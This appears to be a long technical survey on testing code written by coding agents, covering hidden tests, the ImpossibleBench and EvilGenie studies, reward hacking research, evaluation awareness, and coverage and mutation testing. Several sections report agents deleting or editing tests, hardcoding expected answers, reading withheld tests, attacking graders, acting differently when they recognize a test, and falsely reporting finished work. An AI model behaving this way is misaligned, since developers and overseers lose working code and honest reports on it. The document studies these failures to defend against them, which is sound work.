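The agents checked their own work poorly in all three conditions. Without the checker, they wrote 1 to 11 files of unit tests per run, but these tests could not show whether clicking and dragging worked in a browser. Claude once considered a browser test, decided that its unit tests were enough, and then missed 33 of the 222 behaviors. With the checker, Claude ran it 35 to 114 times per run, and neither model left any unit tests of its own. In one run, GPT-5.5 put everything into a single 1,758-line file with no library, but reported that it had delivered reusable components.

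The researchers don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them. They leave open whether the agents knew what they were doing. At one point, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate, but its confident final reports could mean it didn't notice the library was missing.

The study covers one task, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The researchers also had to write demonstration pages for the libraries built without the checker, which could have shifted those scores by up to 8 tests. That is small compared with the 33 to 74 tests these libraries failed.

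More hidden tests of the same page would not have caught the missing libraries. A programmer who tried to use one of the libraries in a second application would have noticed the problem immediately, and a team could automate that check by keeping a small application that uses only the libraries.

### Keeping tests hidden

Hidden tests are most useful when they cover things the developer asked for but the visible tests don't check, such as combinations of features. They also need to match the agent's instructions. In *Rebuild Dossier*, Fawcett (2026) had agents rebuild an online shop and told them to write only what a failing visible test required. The hidden tests covered other parts of the shop. One agent left those parts out, as instructed, and passed none of the 12 hidden tests. Another opened the folder of hidden tests, built four extra parts that only those tests needed, and passed all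 12. Fawcett has since corrected many claims in his report, including that his tool reliably enforced its rules, but this example shows how an agent can score higher on hidden tests by disobeying its instructions.

The simplest protection is to keep hidden tests somewhere the agent has no permission to read, as StrongDM does with many of its scenarios. But a hidden test loses value whenever its result influences the code. A message such as "expected 108, got 120" reveals the answer, and Fawcett found that agents could learn expected results by rerunning hidden tests and reading the failures.

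An agent told only whether a test passed learns less about the test, but it can still work toward passing it. In Ma and colleagues' study, Claude and GPT-5.5 reached 222 seeing only test names and results. When Ahmed and colleagues told Claude 3.7 Sonnet only whether its fix had passed the generated tests, it revised 14 fixes until they passed, but 8 of those still failed the project's own tests.

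Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a faulty program will pass by luck. Suppose each faulty version has an independent 10 percent chance of passing the hidden tests. If an agent submits up to ten faulty versions and the team accepts the first that passes, the chance of accepting one is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent.

A team has to reveal some hidden-test failures so that somebody can fix the faults. It can describe the problem as a user would, without showing the test, then move the test to the visible set and write a new hidden one. The new test has to differ enough from the old one. Once the agent has fixed the query that counts employees by department name, for example, a query that counts them by department location would probably pass too, so a query that joins three tables would be a better test.

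## ImpossibleBench: agents that change or evade the tests

Teams can hide only some of their tests from a coding agent. Most are in the same folders as the code, where the agent can read and edit them. If the agent makes a failing test pass by editing the test, or by writing code that works only for that test, CI still reports success.

Measuring how often agents cheat in this way normally requires someone to inspect the programs that passed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025; Carlini also ran the C compiler project) avoids this by altering existing tests to contradict the written task, so an agent can pass only by breaking its instructions. The pass rate is therefore the cheating rate, and the ideal score is zero.

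### Tests that contradict the task

The online shop's test expects a total of 108 for an order of 120 euros. A "one-off" task would change the expected total to 109. A "conflicting" task would keep the check for 108 and add a check for 109 on the same order.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short programming puzzles from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, making both versions of each. For the SWE-bench tasks, they then ran the altered tests on the unfixed code and on the developers' own fix, and discarded any tests that passed on either.

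Agents had instructions not to change the tests. If a test contradicted the task, they were to stop and explain, not write code to fit the test. They could submit several times and saw which tests had failed.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 49 percent. GPT-4.1 rarely cheated. Agents cheated much less on the puzzles, where GPT-5's rate on the one-off version was 2.9 percent. They cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. This may be because an agent has to understand the code fairly well to find a way around a test.

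These percentages don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where most tests agree with the task. Gabor and colleagues, who built EvilGenie, also object that some of this cheating is arguably desirable. An agent that changes the 109 back to 108 has disobeyed an instruction and should have reported the problem, but it has also corrected a mistake, and the shop's customers would pay the right price. But CI can't distinguish this edit from one that makes a broken program pass.

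### How agents get a false pass

The simplest way to cheat is to delete a test or loosen it until the program passes. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79 percent of the cases where they cheated. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed what a test required and added a comment explaining why the original requirement made no sense.

An agent can also leave the tests unchanged and write code that recognizes their inputs, like the compiler in SpecBench that looked up stored answers. The discount function might return 109 for an order of exactly 120 euros and calculate every other total correctly. GPT-5 and o3 did this more often than Claude. They also wrote code that interfered with how the test compared results, so that a wrong answer counted as right.

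Some agents target the grader, the software that runs the tests and records the score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, describes several cases. According to METR, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark, often by trying to extract the grading criteria from the testing software. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

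### Stricter instructions and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions on the conflicting puzzles. GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under the loosest version, which still forbade changes to the tests, and 1 percent of the time under the strictest, which asked it to stop and explain any contradiction. For o3, the rate fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. The wording did not significantly affect how well the models solved the original puzzles.

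Strict instructions helped much less on SWE-bench, reducing GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 66 to 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent. Simply asking a model not to cheat may have no effect. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero cites, a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts, with or without the instruction "Please do not cheat." Asking it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95 percent.

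Letting agents end the task by requesting human help worked better for some models. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved far less. The option slightly lowered scores on the original tasks, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on work they could have finished.

Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but it also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33 to 38 percent.

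Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks because they could not learn from test failures. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and kept up scores on the original tasks. This was most effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Read-only access did not stop agents from writing code that recognized the tests.

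### Detecting it in EvilGenie

Unlike ImpossibleBench, EvilGenie consists mostly of problems that an agent can solve honestly. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and put each in a folder with its test cases and the script that runs them, all of which the agent could edit. They withheld up to 10 test cases per problem. The table shows, in percent, what three commercial agents did on the 145 problems with sound tests.

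| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2 | 42.1 | 58.6 |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| Stored answers to test cases | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Shortcut that works only for some inputs | 0.7 | 20.7 | 0 |
| Changed the test files | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Deleted a test file | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

Clear cheating was rare on these problems. The tests for the other nine contained errors or rejected some correct answers. On those nine, Codex stored answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini twice. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but agents evidently cheat much more when honest work doesn't pass.

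The researchers compared three ways of detecting cheating, including held-out tests. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were cheating, three were shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's other shortcuts passed both the visible and held-out tests without solving the problem in general.

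Alerts on edited test files did worse. Only Gemini triggered them, and its program was correct each time. It had usually deleted the testing script after passing, apparently because it had been trained to clean up after itself. The alerts also missed every program with stored answers, since storing answers doesn't require editing a test.

The best detector was a model that read the problem and the finished program. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed no known case and raised one false alarm. But the whole study contained only 12 confirmed cases, and people didn't check most of the programs that no detector had flagged.

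The programs in EvilGenie are also short. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 look for cheating in agents' transcripts, and the models caught 86 to 89 percent of it on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. In one case, the task was to stop Django, a web framework, from using outdated names for database settings, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and described the change as "backward compatibility". Claude Opus 4 accepted this explanation, and a hurried human reviewer might have too.

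Alerts on edited tests are still worth having, since they take little effort to set up and would have caught most of Claude's cheating on ImpossibleBench. But a team also needs some way to examine the program itself.

### Whether newer models do it less

Anthropic's models have improved on tests of this kind. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 percent of a set of impossible coding problems, or 20 percent when instructed not to. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45 and 37.5 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

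Cheating has not declined steadily across the industry. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every leading model it tested exploited gaps in its instructions, with the highest rates for xAI's Grok 4 and the lowest for Claude models. In his September review, Rogero calls the evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often "mixed". More capable models seemed to cheat less in SpecBench, but on METR's software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model tested in the same setup. Other studies found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder ones, so a falling cheating rate on a fixed benchmark can simply mean that the tasks have become easy for the models.

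Agents also cheat outside benchmarks. Rogero cites an August study in which the research group Transluce examined real coding sessions for agents that misreported their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained a severe case.

The newest results are especially hard to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on a benchmark still in development, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. But in one of the environments where Fable 5.2 cheated, adding a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark reduced its rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. Developers don't label their work as a benchmark, so for tasks like this one, 34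 percent is probably the better guide. Peralice tried only this one change to the prompt, chosen because it had been the most telling in an earlier post. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Anthropic's audits point to the same problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that a judging model labeled 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 as cases where Mythos treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behavior, or whether it made the model look better or worse. Until someone measures this effect, a low cheating rate on a test that a model can recognize is only weak evidence of how it behaves in real work.

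### Why passing becomes the goal

AI companies train coding models largely by rewarding attempts that pass tests, as Horthy's fastlane example showed. Suppose a model in training makes 100 attempts to fix a hard bug. Five fix it, ten pass by recognizing the test's inputs and returning stored answers, and the rest fail. All 15 passing attempts get the same reward, so training reinforces cheating twice as often as fixing the bug.

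Direct evidence supports this explanation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that training models to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, substantially increased the rate of cheating. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research in which o3 had to choose between what people wanted and what the grader rewarded. As training continued, o3 increasingly chose what the grader rewarded.

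Rewarding models for passing flawed tests doesn't always have this effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with deliberately exploitable graders. Small Qwen 3 models trained on these problems learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. The researchers then trained several models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked to cheat, a Qwen model and one of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models each succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Without being asked, the GPT-OSS model cheated about 25 percent of the time and the Qwen model less than 5 percent, so ability to cheat doesn't explain the difference.

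*why do models task game* suggests that cheating on tests may be part of a general tendency to bluff. Models that cheat more on agent tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. However, the developer's priorities could explain both behaviors.

### What else the cheating models learned

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where cheating earned the reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. According to The Decoder, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary bad actors and pretend to follow safety rules, although nobody had trained or instructed it to deceive. Rogero adds that it disrupted monitoring and sabotaged safety research.

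Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. That would be bad for a software team, because the model would seem fine in conversation but still misbehave as an agent.

Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable during training. The model still learns to cheat on the training tasks, but it does much less of the other harmful behavior. One plausible reason is that cheating with permission doesn't teach the model to break rules, but Rogero writes that nobody understands well why the method works. Anthropic recommends using it alongside other protections. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common fixes can hide bad behavior until something in the context triggers it.

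Companies can also use a second model to check a model's written reasoning for plans to cheat. This helps detect cheating, but Rogero warns against using the second model's verdicts in training, because the first model can learn to hide its plans and keep cheating.

### Protecting the tests

Developers who use agents can control what an agent can edit, though not how its model was trained. They can make the tests read-only, or let the agent edit a working copy and restore the originals before the final run. The second option lets the agent experiment, but developers then can't rely on its report that the tests passed, because it may have edited them.

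Grading in a separate environment gives more protection. The harness copies only the program's code to a clean machine and runs the original tests there, leaving behind anything else the agent changed, such as the settings or the script that runs the tests. A CI service already does much of this if the pull request can't change the CI configuration. Separate grading takes extra computing time and delays results, and the team has to decide which files count as part of the program. Neither measure stops code that recognizes test inputs, so held-out tests and a judging model remain useful.

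Protecting the tests also gets in the way of legitimate work. If the shop raises its discount to 15 percent, the right total for an order of 120 euros becomes 102, and the old test has to change. The Rust version of Bun failed one test only because it did better than the test allowed.

If an agent may never edit tests, it can't correctly implement the 15 percent discount and also pass the old test. The tasks in ImpossibleBench contain the same kind of conflict. The agent can give up, or it can write code that still returns 108 for the order in the old test. A better rule is to let the agent propose a change to a test and require a person to approve it.

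CI can enforce this rule by blocking any pull request that changes a protected test until someone approves the edit. For the new discount, the reviewer would see the expected result change from 108 to 102 and would only need to know what the shop now charges. This takes far less time than reading the whole change. Storing expected results as data, as Vaccari suggests, would make the review even easier.

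But agents write a lot of tests, and a team that reviews all of them may have almost as much to read as before. The team could accept new tests without review and check only deletions, skipped tests and changes to existing tests. New tests could then be weak or wrong without anyone noticing, but they couldn't remove protection the team already had. The team also has to protect the code that tests often share to prepare data or compare results, because one edit there can weaken hundreds of tests without changing any of their files.

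## Code coverage and mutation testing: measuring how good a test suite is

A team that accepts an agent's new tests without reading them needs another way to judge how good they are. Programmers mostly use two measures. Code coverage is the share of a program that the tests execute, and mutation score is the share of small, deliberately planted faults that the tests detect. Software can compute both, so a CI service can block a change that scores too low, and a developer can tell an agent to keep writing tests until the score is high enough. Martin used mutation testing as one of the constraints on his agents.

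### Three kinds of coverage

Suppose a museum's ticket program contains this function:

```
def price(age):
    if age >= 65:
        return 5
    return 10
```

Line coverage, also called statement coverage, is the share of lines that the tests run. A test with age 70 runs the line that returns 5, and a test with age 30 runs the line that returns 10. Together they run every line, so line coverage is 100 percent.

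Branch coverage, or decision coverage, is the share of decision outcomes that the tests cover, where each "if" has two outcomes, true and false. The tests at ages 70 and 30 cover both. Branch coverage can be lower than line coverage when one outcome has no code of its own. For example, if the function set the price to 10 and then lowered it to 5 for older visitors, a single test at age 70 would run every line but miss the case where the visitor is too young for the lower price.

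Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, matters when a decision combines several conditions. Say the museum gives the lower price only to visitors who are at least 65 and live in the city. Tests with a local 70-year-old and a local 30-year-old cover both branches, but they don't show whether the address makes a difference. MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, so the suite would also need a test with a 70-year-old from out of town.

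None of these measures depends on what the tests check. If a programmer removed the expected prices, so that both tests called the function and ignored the answer, coverage would stay at 100 percent. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) uses a "vacuous-test rate" to find tests like these. The paper replaces the code with a stub, a stand-in that doesn't do the real work, and counts how many of the tests that passed on the original code still pass.

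### Planting faults

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on every copy. The suite detects, or "kills", a mutant if at least one test fails on it. The table shows the prices that the museum's function and five of its mutants give for three ages, with an asterisk where a mutant's price differs from the original.

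| Change | Age 70 | Age 30 | Age 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| "At least 65" becomes "more than 65" | 5 | 10 | 10* |
| "At least 65" becomes "less than 65" | 10* | 5* | 10* |
| 65 becomes 66 | 5 | 10 | 10* |
| 5 becomes 6 | 6* | 10 | 6* |
| 10 becomes 11 | 5 | 11* | 5 |

The tests at 70 and 30 detect three of the five mutants, for a mutation score of 60 percent, although every kind of coverage is complete. A test that expects a price of 5 at age 65 detects the other two and raises the score to 100 percent.

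Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original. If the tool changes "at least 65" to "more than 64", the function still charges each person the same price as before, as long as ages are whole numbers. No test can detect this mutant, so the mutation score leaves it out. If it were counted, the best possible score here would be five out of six, or 83 percent. In practice the scores are approximate, because no program can recognize every equivalent mutant.

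Now suppose the museum meant to give the lower price from age 60. All three tests expect the right prices and pass, and coverage and mutation score are both 100 percent, but visitors aged 60 to 64 pay twice what they should. A tool creates mutants by altering the code it is given, and nothing in this code indicates 60, so the mutants lead testers to check ages around 65.

However, mutation testing can expose tests that run the code and compare the result with an expected value but still cannot fail. Suppose the program stores the age limit as `SENIOR_AGE`, and a test checks that `price(SENIOR_AGE)` is 5. If someone changes the limit to 66, the test calls `price(66)` and still passes.

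*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes a case that is harder to spot, in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly an oval called a holding pattern. One mutant gave the aircraft the wrong speed, which made the oval 24 percent narrower, and a test that allowed a deviation of only 6 percent still passed. The test calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function, using the same wrong speed. When Canedo based the expected width on published flight procedures instead, the suite detected 8 more of that module's 46 mutants. These results come from one author testing one system, but any test that gets its expected value from the code it is checking has the same weakness.

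### How well coverage predicts fault detection

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five Java systems, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. From each system's tests they drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, and so on, up to 3,000 where a system had enough). For each of the 31,000 suites, they measured coverage and the share of mutants it detected. They counted a mutant as equivalent if the system's full test suite missed it, which probably excluded some real faults.

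They measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, which compares suites two at a time. It is the number of pairs in which the suite with more coverage also detected more mutants, minus the number in which it detected fewer, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means that the suite with more coverage always detected more mutants, and 0 means that it detected more as often as it detected fewer.

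For line coverage, τ ranged from 0.81 to 0.95, so in at least nine out of ten pairs of suites, the suite with more coverage detected more mutants. But a suite with more tests will usually cover more code and detect more mutants anyway. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the relationship weakened. For Apache POI, a library for reading Microsoft Office files, τ fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and the kind of coverage. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero.

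Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than line coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but makes a poor target. They also questioned the aviation standard DO-178B, which requires MC/DC for the most critical aircraft software, because the requirement may add cost without improving quality. Their evidence on that point is indirect, since they measured a related but more demanding kind of coverage, and few of their random suites covered nearly all the code.

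Another study from the same year, of 250 Java projects, found that coverage was a strong predictor and that adding the number of tests did not improve the prediction. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) tried to resolve the contradiction in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*. Their team included researchers from both studies, including Holmes.

Chen and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't hold the number of tests fixed. Developers write a test when they see that a line has none, rather than aiming for a set number, and the new test increases both coverage and the size of the suite. Comparing only suites of equal size therefore removes much of the benefit of aiming for coverage. The number of tests is also fairly arbitrary, because a programmer can put ten checks into one test or spread them over ten. And a random selection of existing tests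 doesn't resemble a suite that a person or tool would write.

This is a good answer for a developer who wonders whether to ask for more coverage, since the developer wants the additional tests. But Inozemtseva and Holmes's warning about targets still holds. The museum's suite had full coverage both when it detected 60 percent of the mutants and when it detected all of them.

### Whether mutants resemble real faults

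Both 2014 studies of coverage judged tests by whether they detected planted faults, which is useful only if suites that detect planted faults also detect real ones. Also in 2014, René Just and colleagues examined 357 real faults from five Java programs. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the study, suites that detected more mutants were also better at detecting the real faults, even after accounting for coverage. Mutation score was a better guide to real fault detection than line coverage was.

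Just and colleagues also looked for mutants coupled to each real fault, meaning that tests that detect the mutants also detect the fault. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), 262 of the 357 faults (73 percent) had such mutants. For another 32, the tool would have needed stronger or new ways of changing code to produce them. The remaining 63 (18 percent) were not coupled to mutants at all.

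Mike Papadakis and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion in 2018. They used 231 of the same faults and drew random suites of fixed sizes, much as Inozemtseva and Holmes had done. Among suites of the same size, mutation score correlated at most weakly with whether a suite detected the real fault.

Chen and colleagues found a statistical problem with this result. A suite either detects a particular fault or doesn't, so if nearly all suites of a given size detect it, the mutation score has little variation to predict. In one case, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detected the fault. A suite made up of a random tenth of all the tests has about a 91 percent chance of including at least one of those 23 (1 − 0.9<sup>23</sup> ≈ 0.91). Even a perfect predictor would then reach a correlation of only about 0.56, and for many other faults the maximum was lower. The weak correlations therefore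 don't show that mutants are a poor guide.

The team then compared the measures in a more realistic way. For each of the 231 faults, they built suites by going through the developers' tests in random order, keeping a test only if it covered something new or, for other suites, only if it detected a new mutant. At equal sizes, choosing by coverage worked at least as well as choosing by mutants until no remaining test could add coverage, and both beat choosing at random. After that point, choosing by mutants still added useful tests. The best strategy was to use coverage first and then mutants. This also takes less computation than using mutants throughout, because measuring coverage takes one run of the suite and mutation testing can take thousands.

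### Mutants in code review at Google

Google runs about 500 million tests a day, so it cannot run whole suites against every possible mutant. Its developers also found mutation scores hard to act on. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that shows developers individual mutants instead of a score.

When a developer submits a change for review, the system plants faults only in the changed lines that tests already run, with at most one per line. It skips code such as logging statements, where a fault is rarely worth a test. It can display mutants that the tests miss next to the code, up to seven per file. For the museum's function, it might show that changing `>=` to `>` made no test fail. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask for a test, and the author can click "Not useful".

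The filtering is important. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) reports that Google's developers initially classified 85 percent of the mutants as unproductive.

Petrović and colleagues studied six years of data, with almost 15 million mutants in 446,604 files, and compared these files with others whose developers saw only coverage. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed when they worked on it, and the fewer new mutants survived its tests. Testing did not increase in this way for files with only coverage. Teams chose whether to use the system, so those that joined may already have cared more about testing, but the researchers ruled out some other explanations, such as larger code changes.

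The researchers also examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google had fixed. For each, they planted faults in the buggy code and looked for a mutant that passed the old tests but failed the tests added with the fix. They found one for 1,043 bugs, or about 70 percent. Tests already ran that code, so a coverage report would not have flagged it. A developer who saw one of these mutants might have written a test that exposed the bug, though the study can't show how often that would have happened.

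The researchers inspected 50 of the other 459 bugs. For 23 of them, they could think of no kind of planted fault that would have helped. Some of these bugs were subtle mistakes in settings, and others came from a wrong specification or protocol. The museum's age limit is an example of a wrong specification, because the function correctly carries out the wrong rule.

Google's system relies heavily on people reading code. Authors and reviewers often reject a mutant because a test that detected it would be a bad test, and they can only make that decision if they read the change.

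### Meta's planted privacy bugs

Standard mutation testing tools make generic changes, such as replacing one comparison with another. Meta instead uses a language model to plant the kinds of faults it is most worried about. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH and its use against privacy bugs.

The model receives a past privacy bug, a piece of current code and its existing tests, and writes a version of the code with a similar bug. If the existing tests still pass, they have missed the bug. The model then judges whether the two versions behave differently and, if so, writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the faulty version. ACH runs the test on both versions to confirm that it does.

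In late 2024 Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) from products including Instagram and WhatsApp, and obtained 571 tests. Each detected a planted fault that the existing tests had missed, but 277 of them ran no additional lines of code. A tool that kept only tests that increased line coverage would have discarded those 277.

The model often failed to plant a fault. A quarter of its mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests were identical to the original code. Others differed only in a comment announcing a bug that the model had not written, and these comments sometimes misled the model when it judged whether the two versions were equivalent. In a sample checked by hand, removing the comments and discarding identical code raised the share of equivalent mutants that ACH caught from 47 to 96 percent. The equivalent mutants that ACH misses waste only computing time. No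 test can distinguish them from the original code, so ACH never produces tests for them and engineers never have to look at them.

Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted only 73 percent, even though each test detected a fault that no earlier test could. The acceptance rate was 90 percent at Messenger and 56 percent at WhatsApp, a difference the researchers think may come from the teams' cultures. The engineers considered only 36 percent of the tests relevant to privacy, but accepted many of the others for covering tricky cases or substantial untested code. They tended to reject tests that checked trivial code or used outdated functions.

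ACH also requires each test to pass on the current code, so its tests can help Meta catch privacy bugs introduced later, but not ones already in the code.

### SQLite: full coverage and a fuzzer

SQLite, a database engine built into many other programs, is one of the most thoroughly tested programs. *How SQLite Is Tested* (2026) reports that the project has 590 times as much test code as program code. The tests reach 100 percent branch coverage and 100 percent modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) of SQLite's core.

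For much of its history, SQLite's testing concentrated on coverage. In 2014, a new fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop, appeared. It monitors which parts of a program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that cause new behavior, and alters them further. For a while, fuzzers found many problems in SQLite. Most were assertions that were false in obscure circumstances, but American Fuzzy Lop also found a fair number of crashes and a few wrong results.

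A test suite with complete branch coverage can still miss such bugs because branch coverage counts each decision separately. A function with 20 independent "if" statements in a row has 40 branch outcomes, and two tests can cover them all, one where every condition is true and one where every condition is false. But the function has 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible paths, and a crash may happen on only one of them. The crash may also happen only with an unusual value, such as a damaged number in a database file.

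SQLite's developers add that MC/DC can make code more vulnerable. Defensive checks handle situations that should never occur. Because tests can't reach these checks, the checks lower the coverage score. A programmer aiming for 100 percent therefore has a reason to delete them, but without them a malicious input is more likely to cause harm. The developers keep SQLite's checks and mark them so that the coverage tool ignores them.

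The project now spends most of its testing time on fuzzing. Its own fuzzer alters the database file and the query together, and bug reports from outside fuzzers have almost stopped since it was introduced. The developers still maintain full coverage because it lets them fix what fuzzers find with little risk of breaking something else. They think full coverage probably wouldn't be worth the effort for a typical application.

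SQLite also uses mutation testing. A script changes each branch in the compiled program so that the program always or never takes it, then checks whether a test fails. Some of these changes are harmless. For example, SQLite computes a hash of each table's name to find the table quickly. One change makes every hash zero, so SQLite searches a longer list but still finds the right table. The developers mark such branches with comments so that the script skips them, and they have to understand the code to know which ones to mark.

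Before each release, people also work through a checklist of about 200 items by hand. The developers say this sometimes reveals problems even when the test itself passed.

### Telling an agent to raise the score

Agents are good at raising whichever metric they have access to. In *Testuary*, Kammler and Sobania (2026) had the model DeepSeek V4 Pro write tests for 45 Python files. On average, a suite written in one attempt covered 94 percent of the lines and detected 70 percent of the mutants. Merging 25 such suites raised line coverage to 99 percent and mutant detection to 83 percent.

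An agent then worked on coverage alone, using a list of the code that the tests had not reached. It raised coverage above 99.9 percent but added only 0.34 points to the mutation score, partly because there was little coverage left to gain. When an agent next received the list of surviving mutants, the mutation score rose by 15.4 points to 98.6 percent, while coverage hardly changed. In an earlier experiment on small programs, *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), the same kind of feedback produced scores of about 89 percent. By comparison, agents that wrote tests from specifications in *TestSuiteBench* (2026) scored between 38 and 56 percent.

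A coverage target can encourage trivial tests. Merz (2026), a former Meta engineer, writes in *AI usage generates a fragile codebase* that agents often produce many tests for functions that only store or return a value. These tests do little good, and the line coverage figure doesn't show what is missing. Merz is reporting an impression. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared human and agent-written tests in more than 200,000 files and found a similar split between strong and weak checks in both. The agents tested common edge cases, such as zero and missing values, more often than people did.

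Agents can also raise a mutation score without testing anything useful. For example, a test could compare the function's source code with a saved copy. It would fail on every mutant, even an equivalent one, and get a perfect score without checking any prices. Testuary has to look for such tests and remove them.

Crashes can also inflate the mutation score, because a test that calls a function and ignores the result will still "detect" any mutant that crashes. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses mutants to reward models during training and gives credit only when an assertion fails.

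Even an honest agent can do damage if the code is already wrong. Suppose someone asks an agent to raise the mutation score of the museum's function, whose age limit should be 60 but is 65. One mutant changes 65 to 64, and only a test at age 64 can detect it. The agent reads the code and writes a test that expects a 64-year-old to pay 10. The score goes up, but CI will then block any correction to the age limit until someone changes the test too.

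Language models make this mistake. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives the example of a faulty function that compares two pieces of text. A model given the faulty code treated its wrong answer as intended and wrote a test requiring it, but wrote a test for the right answer when given the correct code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an earlier study in which writing tests from faulty code lowered fault detection from 25 percent to about 14 percent. The paper adds that judging tests by whether they pass and what they cover favors the bad ones, since they pass on the faulty code and cover it.

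*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, reports that coverage and mutation scores can help to compare models' tests when the code is probably correct, but are less reliable when the aim is to find existing bugs. A team can reasonably let an agent raise the test suite's mutation score to protect a program that has worked for years. The team has much less reason to assume that the current behavior is right in code that an agent wrote an hour ago.

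It helps to get the expected results from somewhere other than the code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) kept the test inputs but had a model work out the expected results from a written description of the task, without showing it the faulty program. A team could do the same with inputs found through mutation testing, or ask a person for the expected results. If the agent asked the museum's ticket office what a 64-year-old pays, the answer would be 5, and a test expecting 5 would fail.

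## Test-driven development: trials with programmers and use with agents

In test-driven development (TDD), programmers write each test before the code it checks. An agent that reads the museum's faulty function may write a test that passes only when the price is wrong, but it couldn't copy that fault if the function didn't exist yet. Kent Beck, an American programmer, popularized TDD around 2000, and researchers have argued ever since about whether it works. Coding agents have revived interest in it because a failing test serves as a precise instruction for an agent.

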